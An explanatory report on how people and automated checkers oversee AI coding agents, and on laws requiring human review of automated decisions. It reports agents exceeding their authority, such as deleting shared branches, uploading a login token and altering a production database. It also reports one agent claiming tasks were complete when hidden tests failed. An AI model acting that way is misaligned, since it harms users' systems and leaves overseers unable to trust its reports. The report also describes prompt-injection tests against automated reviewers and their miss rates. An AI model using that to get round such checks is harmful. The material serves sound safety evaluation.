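Some actions by software agents, such as deleting a database, can't be reversed on appeal the way the removal of a post can. Human review of these agents, which may take hundreds of actions in one session, has therefore relied heavily on *permission prompts*, in which the agent shows its user a proposed action and waits for an answer. Most of the evidence concerns coding agents, which edit a program's files and run commands on a computer, particularly Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In 2026 both companies introduced a second AI model that can answer these prompts for the user.

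### Agents that exceed their authority

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents did more than anyone had asked, and *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives three examples. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a program) from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter a production database (one that a live service depends on). Anthropic describes all three as overeager because they were trying to help but went beyond what the user intended. An agent can also misjudge what a command will affect, or follow malicious instructions planted in a file or web page (*prompt injection*).

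### One command, layer by layer

Suppose a user tells an agent to "clean up old branches", a request from Anthropic's log. The agent lists the branches on the shared server, picks those whose names fit a pattern and writes a command to delete them. The command may meet the following layers, though few users have all of them switched on:

1. **Plan approval.** In plan mode, the agent first describes what it intends to do. A user who reads that it will delete branches from the server can correct it before it runs anything.
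2. **An isolated workspace, or sandbox.** This limits which files the agent can change and whether it can reach the network. Claude Code can write only to the folder where the user started it and the folders inside that one, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026). Codex has no network access by default. The branches are on a server, so the command has to leave the sandbox.
3. **Lists of allowed and forbidden actions.** OpenAI (2026) lets its own staff's agents view proposed code changes without approval, for example, and blocks certain websites. A rule against deleting branches from the server would stop the command here.
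4. **A permission prompt.** In manual mode, the user sees the command and approves or refuses it.
5. **An automated check.** In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model judges the command instead of the user. It should block this one, because the request was vague, the deletion is hard to reverse and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

When an action is blocked, the agent is told why and is supposed to find a safer way to continue or ask the user. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Codex ends the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

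A sandbox or a rule gives the same result every time, while a person or a model may judge the same command differently at different times. But people can write rules that are too broad. Some users allow every command that starts with "python", even though a Python program can do almost anything. Claude Code suspends such rules in auto mode. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it also ignores a project's settings file if the file would switch the session to auto mode, so a downloaded project can't give the agent more authority this way.

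### How the automated check decides

Some actions in Claude Code never reach the check. Reading and searching files changes nothing, and users can undo edits inside the project with version control. For other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, the check works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. Only if it objects does the second stage reason through the case and make the final decision. Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions:

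| Actions | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by agents of Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage therefore cuts false alarms from 85 to 4 in every 1,000 harmless actions, but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is the most relevant figure because it comes from actions that really happened, but there were only 52 of them, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly counted it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic concedes that for someone who carefully reads every prompt, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression".

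Anthropic and OpenAI differ on what the checking model should see. Anthropic's sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to approve an action, or the results of earlier actions, which may contain planted instructions. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel a particular job, the check can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up. OpenAI's reviewer sees the agent's messages and the results of its actions, but not its hidden reasoning. Anthropic found that its check did worse on overeager actions when it also saw the agent's messages and results, but nobody seems to have compared the two designs using the same model.

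Codex also sends fewer actions to its reviewer, only those that need to leave the sandbox or otherwise require approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer. A user in manual mode would have had to answer all 720. The reviewer refused seven, after which the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

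On artificial test cases, OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections in three categories of attack. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled it in some cases, and that it isn't designed to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions. The reviewer also can't catch harm inside the sandbox, where an agent could still ruin the user's project.

### What users do as they gain experience

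Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people supervised Claude Code when manual approval was still the default. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

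One interpretation is that users come to trust the agent and check its work less. Anthropic favours the interpretation that users stop approving each step and instead monitor the work, intervening when something goes wrong. Both can be true, since a user may trust the agent with routine steps and still monitor its overall direction.

The interruptions are good evidence that experienced users pay attention, but weaker evidence that their oversight prevents harm. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the five most common reasons was to stop a dangerous action. Watching also works better against slow mistakes than fast ones, because a user can redirect an agent that has spent ten minutes on the wrong approach but probably can't stop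 a deletion that takes a second.

Experience may not explain the whole pattern. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and that some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a default they dislike. Users who reach 750 sessions also presumably liked the agent from the start.

In Anthropic's data from other companies' software, people were also less involved in complex work. They appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people may do it least on the tasks where agents are least reliable.

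### The planted command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) provides more direct evidence on permission prompts. Users approved 97% of the prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off.

The 97% approval rate doesn't show whether reviewers are careful. If nearly all commands are harmless, careful and careless reviewers will both approve nearly all of them, and OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99%. The 39% figure for plans also doesn't show that users are good at spotting danger, since they may reject a plan simply because they prefer a different design.

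A better test is whether people refuse a command that they clearly should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research company for what they knew only as a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. (Approving it did nothing, since only the text had changed.) The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's figures imply the following breakdown:

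| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Asking these testers to approve whatever the automated check allowed would have added almost nothing. Together they would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) for the check alone. The testers were also less likely to refuse the commands the check missed (5%) than those it blocked (15%).

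Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the evidence that people miss rare targets and grow used to accepting a machine's output. But testers who click through prompts quickly may be more likely to reach 50 of them, so some of the drop could come from comparing different people. Auto mode's refusal rate stayed the same throughout.

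The study has important limits. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result because it was testing its own product. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose by approving a bad command. The planted commands were obviously dangerous, whereas the 52 overeager actions in Anthropic's earlier test were real, and the check missed 17% of those. Real users may well do better than the testers' 13.6%, but they would have to do more than six times better to match the check, which seems unlikely for people who answer dozens of prompts a day.

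Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems by hand. If they follow that advice, manual sessions will contain more of the work that could cause serious harm, even if people review it well. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often ordinary sessions go wrong.

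Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August. In October, Anthropic announced that it would also make auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps.

### Tests by other organisations

Anthropic commissioned two outside tests. In one, Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the check in response, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%, and it also improved on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The attacks were designed to be hard to catch, so the miss rate on ordinary work should be lower.

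The second company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt injections ten times each. No attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automated reviewer. But even with the check switched off, only 0.09% of attempts on average succeeded against the latest Claude models. Most of their resistance in this test came from the models themselves, so the test is weak evidence of how much the check adds. OpenAI has since released a newer version of its reviewer.

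An academic test found a much smaller reduction in harm than the 89% in Anthropic's experiment. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 682 tasks in which the obvious way to carry out a request would cause harm, such as leaking a password or deleting data. Claude Code's auto mode ended with harm in 14.8% of tasks, about a quarter less than the 19.7% for an agent that needed no approval.

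Part of the gap may come from the set-up. Wu and colleagues used other companies' models for both the agent and the check, so they tested the design of auto mode rather than the product most people use. The agent without approval also ran in different software. But the tasks were harder too. In Anthropic's experiment the danger was visible in the command, whereas here it often depended on the files the command would use. For example, a clean-up command that deletes temporary files in one project may delete the source code in another.

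Wu and colleagues therefore built a check that runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, records its effects and shows them to the approving model. If the model rejects the command, the system restores the earlier state. When this check replaced the built-in one in Claude Code, with the same models, the share of tasks with harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. On a second set of tasks, the researchers paired each dangerous command with an identical but harmless one. Their approving model blocked 61.8% of the harmless commands when it was given only the text, and 1.0% when it was given the effects.

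Wu and colleagues tested their own system against rivals and ran each task only once. Their method also can't undo anything that has left the isolated copy, such as an email. Still, a person at a permission prompt has the same difficulty as the text-based check, because the prompt shows the command but not its effects. Showing users the effects might help them too, but the researchers did not test this.

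*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents with written rules, with and without a gate that enforced them. The gate refused requests in 5 of 90 steps. With neutral instructions and no gate, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. These numbers are too small to support much of a conclusion, and the study draws none. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but notes that it still missed 11% of the planted commands. He wants more independent confirmation that it resists prompt injection.

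### Which decisions are worth a person's attention

A check that misses a smaller share of dangerous actions can still let more through in total if agents take more actions. In Anthropic's experiment, testers let through 86.4% of the dangerous commands and auto mode let through 11.0%. An agent in auto mode could therefore take nearly eight times as many actions before the same number of dangerous ones got through. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. That doesn't mean it takes nine times as many actions overall, but longer and more ambitious runs may offset some of the safety gain.

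Permission prompts probably fail partly because there are so many and few matter. In the February study, 0.8% of actions taken through Anthropic's public API appeared to be irreversible. If the same share held for an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day, a person who approved only the irreversible ones would see eight requests. She could take a few minutes over each and would have less reason to expect the next one to be harmless. But identifying those eight is difficult, since a model made the 0.8% estimate and may have missed some irreversible actions.

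Reserving whole types of action for people is easier, and some users already do it. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Garner Health, a healthcare company, who set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, has Claude review colleagues' code but reads each review before it goes out. At Gusto, a payroll and software company, an engineer leaves auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and verifies each action by hand. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so they may not be typical, but their rules are sensible because a rule about emails, for example, doesn't require anyone to judge how risky a particular email is.

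Plans are also worth reviewing because there are far fewer of them than commands, they come before any harm is done, and users are well placed to judge whether a plan describes the work they want. But a plan to "remove old branches" doesn't specify which branches, so a user could approve it with the wrong ones in mind. A plan is a much better basis for approval if it names what the agent will delete, what it will send and which systems it will touch.

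Agents can also bring decisions to people. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and 35% of the times it stopped were to offer a choice between approaches. These questions are a useful form of escalation, but they can't be the only one, because an overeager agent often doesn't recognize that there is anything to ask.

Finished code is worth reviewing before it goes live, while someone can still easily reject it. The reviewer shouldn't rely on the agent's own account. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Codex went through 36 steps under the written rules, and in 11 of them it reported that the task was complete although fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that agents quickly produce more code than people can review thoroughly,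 and propose automated review as one safeguard. Anthropic says that business users in auto mode submit about 25% more sets of code changes, so removing permission prompts moves some of the work to the people who review the results.

An organisation can also review a sample of the actions its automated check allowed, much as a platform can audit posts it left up. OpenAI logs its agents' requests, approvals, results and blocked network connections. When a security alert goes off, another AI system uses the logs to work out what happened and passes its analysis to the security team. But alerts, like appeals, reveal only some mistakes, so they can't replace sampling.

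Attention is probably most useful before the agent starts, when someone chooses which files, passwords and services it can reach. Willison responded to auto mode by looking harder for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. An agent that has no password for the production database can't delete it, even if the user approves the command and the automated check allows it.

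## When the law requires a person to review

Under Chow's rule, the operator chooses which cases a person reviews, but for some decisions the law requires human review. The main legal rules differ in what they cover and when the person must act, and several require less than people often assume.

| Rule | Decisions it covers | When a person has to act |
|---|---|---|
| EU: General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on someone | Before the decision, or on request afterwards if an exception applies |
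| EU: Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | Complaints about a platform's moderation decisions | On appeal |
| EU: AI Act, Article 14 | Uses of AI that the Act classes as high-risk | While the system is in use |
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Much the same as the GDPR | Usually on request afterwards |
| California: SB 1120 | Health insurers' denials of care as medically unnecessary | Before the denial |
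| California: SB 947 | Firing and disciplining employees | Before the employer acts |

### Article 22 and its exceptions

The GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in its preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reads this right as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody objects.

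The prohibition has three exceptions. A company may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. In each case the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A lender that qualifies for an exception can therefore refuse a loan automatically, as long as a person reviews the case if the applicant asks.

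Article 22 can matter for moderation too, because platforms may process personal data when they look for illegal posts, as the EDPB (2025), the board of the EU's privacy regulators, notes in its guidelines. Whether it applies then depends largely on how serious the effect is. Removing one joke is much less serious than refusing a loan, but suspending an account that someone earns a living from is plausibly comparable.

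### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having a machine produce only a score and a person make the decision. The CJEU considered such an arrangement in December 2023. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes the case as the court's first chance to interpret the article.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions. On that view, SCHUFA had made no automated decision that it would have to explain to her. The lender couldn't explain the score either, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

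The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise, companies could get around Article 22 by having one company calculate the score and another act on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application. The ruling did not ban credit scoring. As the court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), explains, the German court still had to determine whether German law contained a valid exception.

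A score that in effect settles the matter therefore still falls under Article 22, even if a bank employee signs every refusal. But the court didn't specify how strong the score's influence has to be, and how often employees agree with the score is a poor measure of that influence. If loan officers refuse 97 of 100 applicants with low scores, they may be deferring to the score, or they may have checked each application and agreed. A bank could find out by giving some officers the same applications without the scores. If those officers refused only 60, the scores would account for 37 of the 97 refusals.

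The judgment's implications are less clear for a platform that calculates its own scores and employs its own reviewers. Part of the court's reasoning concerned the gap in protection that arises when three parties are involved, and a platform that holds all the information can explain its scores. Still, the court's broad definition of a decision doesn't depend on who employs the reviewer.

### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

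The Digital Services Act requires a person to check a removal only if the user complains, not before it takes effect. Article 20(6), which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, requires platforms to decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not by automated systems alone. If the complaint gives sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. A rejection like Meta's in the Al-Shifa video appeal, based only on a classifier score, would not meet this standard.

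The word "supervision" leaves room for argument. It could mean that a person decides each complaint, or that qualified staff oversee a system which drafts most of the answers. The stricter reading is less impractical than it might seem. The 165 million appeals that EU users made in two years come to about 226,000 a day. At two minutes each, they would keep roughly 1,100 people busy for seven hours a day across all platforms, and TikTok alone has more than 3,700 moderators for the EU. (Peaks in demand and the number of languages would raise the total.)

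EU law is stricter about some kinds of content. The Copyright Directive requires a person to review a decision to block or remove an upload when a user complains. The regulation on terrorist content requires safeguards, in particular human oversight and verification, when platforms use technical measures. But it also usually gives a platform only one hour to obey an official removal order, which leaves little time for careful verification.

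### The AI Act

The AI Act regulates how companies build and run a system more than how they decide a particular case. *Article 14* requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

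Neither article requires a person to approve every output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate.

Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is probably the weakest requirement on the list, since knowing about a bias doesn't remove it. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had training in AI and still did much worse when ChatGPT's advice was wrong.

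These duties don't apply yet. This summer, the EU postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III (FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). These uses include employment, education, migration and access to essential services (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). For AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, the duties start on 2 August 2028 (European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*). Content moderation isn't on the high-risk list, so Article 14 won't cover a moderation gate unless the EU extends the list.

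### The UK and California

The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions without relying on one of the three exceptions, as long as they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

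The new law treats a decision as solely automated if it involves no meaningful human involvement. Under *Article 22A*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The provision makes a token signature harder to defend but doesn't specify how much a reviewer has to do.

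Since January 2025, California's SB 1120 has barred software used by health insurers from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other professional who is competent in the clinical issue must decide, after considering the patient's history and the treating provider's recommendation. The law doesn't stop insurers from approving care automatically. Treating denials and approvals differently makes sense if a wrongful denial does far more harm than a wrongful approval. A newer law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

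California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", applies a similar idea to jobs. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) explains that employers may not rely solely on an automated system to fire or discipline an employee. If they rely *primarily* on one, a person must corroborate the result using the data behind it or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. Employers may not use a result that the reviewer can't corroborate or finds misleading.

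In an example from National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026), software reads timecards and flags an employee for chronic absence, but her file shows that she was on protected leave. The reviewer would catch this error by opening the file, but checking only the timecards would confirm the flag. The law seems to permit checking only the timecards, because it accepts the system's own data as corroboration.

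The law has other gaps. It doesn't define "primarily relies", so an employer may claim that the software was only one of several factors. The version that Newsom vetoed in 2025 would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). The new law therefore doesn't protect self-employed drivers if a system automatically closes their app accounts.

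Corroboration is a stronger requirement than the power to override. The AI Act mostly requires what Baum and Laux call a switch, so under Article 14 the system's output can stand if the overseer does nothing. California's SB 947 requires what they call a gate, so an employer that has relied primarily on the software can't act until someone finds support for the result.

### What makes a review meaningful

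The rules suggest that the reviewer needs authority to change the outcome, the competence to judge it, the relevant information, and enough time to use it. The first row of the table draws on the EU privacy regulators' 2018 guidance on Article 22.

| Rule | Authority | Competence | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR guidance | Can change the decision | Required | All relevant data | Not mentioned |
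| Digital Services Act | Platform must reverse unfounded decisions | "Appropriately qualified" | The complaint | No minimum |
| AI Act | Can override or stop the system | Required, with training | The system's limits and how to read its output | No minimum |
| SB 1120 | Makes the decision | Licence and relevant expertise | Patient's history and provider's recommendation | No minimum for each case |
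| SB 947 | Employer can't use an uncorroborated result | Not specified | System's data or other evidence | No minimum |

No rule in the table sets a minimum time for each case, yet without enough time the other three do little good. Suppose a platform's classifier proposes account suspensions and a reviewer confirms 300 of them an hour, which gives her 12 seconds for each. She may be well trained and have a button that cancels a suspension, but she will use it less if her manager questions every cancellation but no confirmations.

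The information she needs may be one click away, but she doesn't have time to read it. If a suspension rests on five posts, her 12 seconds allow 2.4 seconds for each and none for the conversations around them or the account owner's explanation. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, she could read 48 words. If a proper review takes four minutes, the platform would need 20 reviewers to do the work she appears to be doing alone.

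Twelve seconds can be enough for a review in some cases. If 300 new accounts all post the same scam link within a minute, a reviewer can investigate the group once and confirm the suspensions together. The platform should describe this as one review of a group, because the reviewer would not separately check an innocent account that the software had included by mistake.

The reviewer's confirmation rate is weaker evidence of how carefully she reviews than her speed is. As with permission prompts, even a careful reviewer approves nearly everything if errors are rare. To find out whether she notices wrongful suspensions, the platform would have to plant some in her queue.

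The laws would treat the reviewer's work differently. The Digital Services Act doesn't require a human reviewer for first decisions. If she were rejecting 300 appeals an hour, the platform could show that a qualified employee had handled them, but it would struggle to show that she had considered the complaints. Under the GDPR, a regulator could well conclude that the suspensions were solely automated, and the platform would then need an exception if their effects were serious enough. If she were instead relying on software to suspend 300 employees an hour from work in California, she would have to corroborate each result, which is hardly possible in 12 seconds.

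A platform could therefore comply with the Digital Services Act, and probably help its users more, by letting the system suspend accounts without prior human approval and moving the reviewer to appeals. In a seven-hour day, she could spend four minutes on each of 105 appeals and consider what the users tell her, instead of confirming 2,100 suspensions.

### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by machines, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require that human involvement be meaningful.

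His first objection is that all three rely on officials to notice when an algorithm is wrong and overrule it, which people can't do reliably. The evidence suggests that officials often defer to bad advice and override good advice, and telling them to be meaningfully involved doesn't give them the ability to distinguish the two.

Green's second objection is that the rules make poor systems acceptable. An agency that wants to use a dubious algorithm can promise that an official will check every result. The promise reassures the public and diverts attention from whether the agency should use the algorithm at all. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official. Similarly, the platform could blame the reviewer with 300 suspensions an hour for any wrongful suspension, even though it had set her pace.

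Later evidence supports the first objection in some settings, most clearly in the planted-command experiment, where testers refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. But oversight can work, because people improve results on tasks where they are better than the machine. The objection is most convincing against rules that require human review everywhere, regardless of whether the reviewer is likely to know better than the machine.

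Green would make institutions responsible instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. It could not rely on its officials to catch the algorithm's errors without evidence that they do. The public would then review these justifications, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

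### Review as a hearing

In his first objection, Green judges reviewers mainly by the errors they catch, but people may have other reasons to want a human decision-maker. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list several roles for a person besides correcting errors, including giving reasons, protecting the dignity of those affected, taking responsibility and slowing the process down. On this view, someone who loses an account or a job is entitled to put her case to a person who can respond to it, even if that person is no more accurate than the machine.

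The GDPR links human intervention to the affected person's right to express a view and contest the decision. Hearing from that person can improve accuracy in a way that checking a score can't. An employee who was on protected leave knows why she was absent, and if she can explain this, the reviewer doesn't have to guess what the software missed. The European Media Freedom Act requires an earlier hearing for news organisations, which normally get 24 hours to respond before a large platform suspends their service or restricts their content.

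This is a good defence of appeals, but it doesn't apply to the reviewer who confirms 300 suspensions an hour without hearing from anyone. The four tests are also still needed, because a reviewer who listens but lacks the power or time to change the outcome offers at most courtesy. A right to review that people must request does little for those who don't know about it, so an operator still has to look for errors that nobody contests.

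Another reply is that a person can be useful without catching individual mistakes. An overseer who misses most wrongful suspensions may still notice that their number has risen tenfold since the morning and stop the system, which Article 14 requires that she be able to do. The AI Act also treats oversight as one of several safeguards, meant especially for risks that remain after the others. That partly answers Green's worry about legitimacy. But the Act doesn't set a share of errors that overseers must catch, so a provider could supply the stop button and the training without anyone finding out whether they work.

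Requiring evidence, as Green demands, would fill that gap but cause some delay. The evidence would also go out of date, because a new model makes different mistakes and reviewers in a busier office have less time for each case. But planting errors is an easy test, and an agency could repeat it whenever it changes the model or the workload. Asking for public approval each time would be much slower, so it would make sense to reserve that for the first adoption and for changes that give the system more authority.
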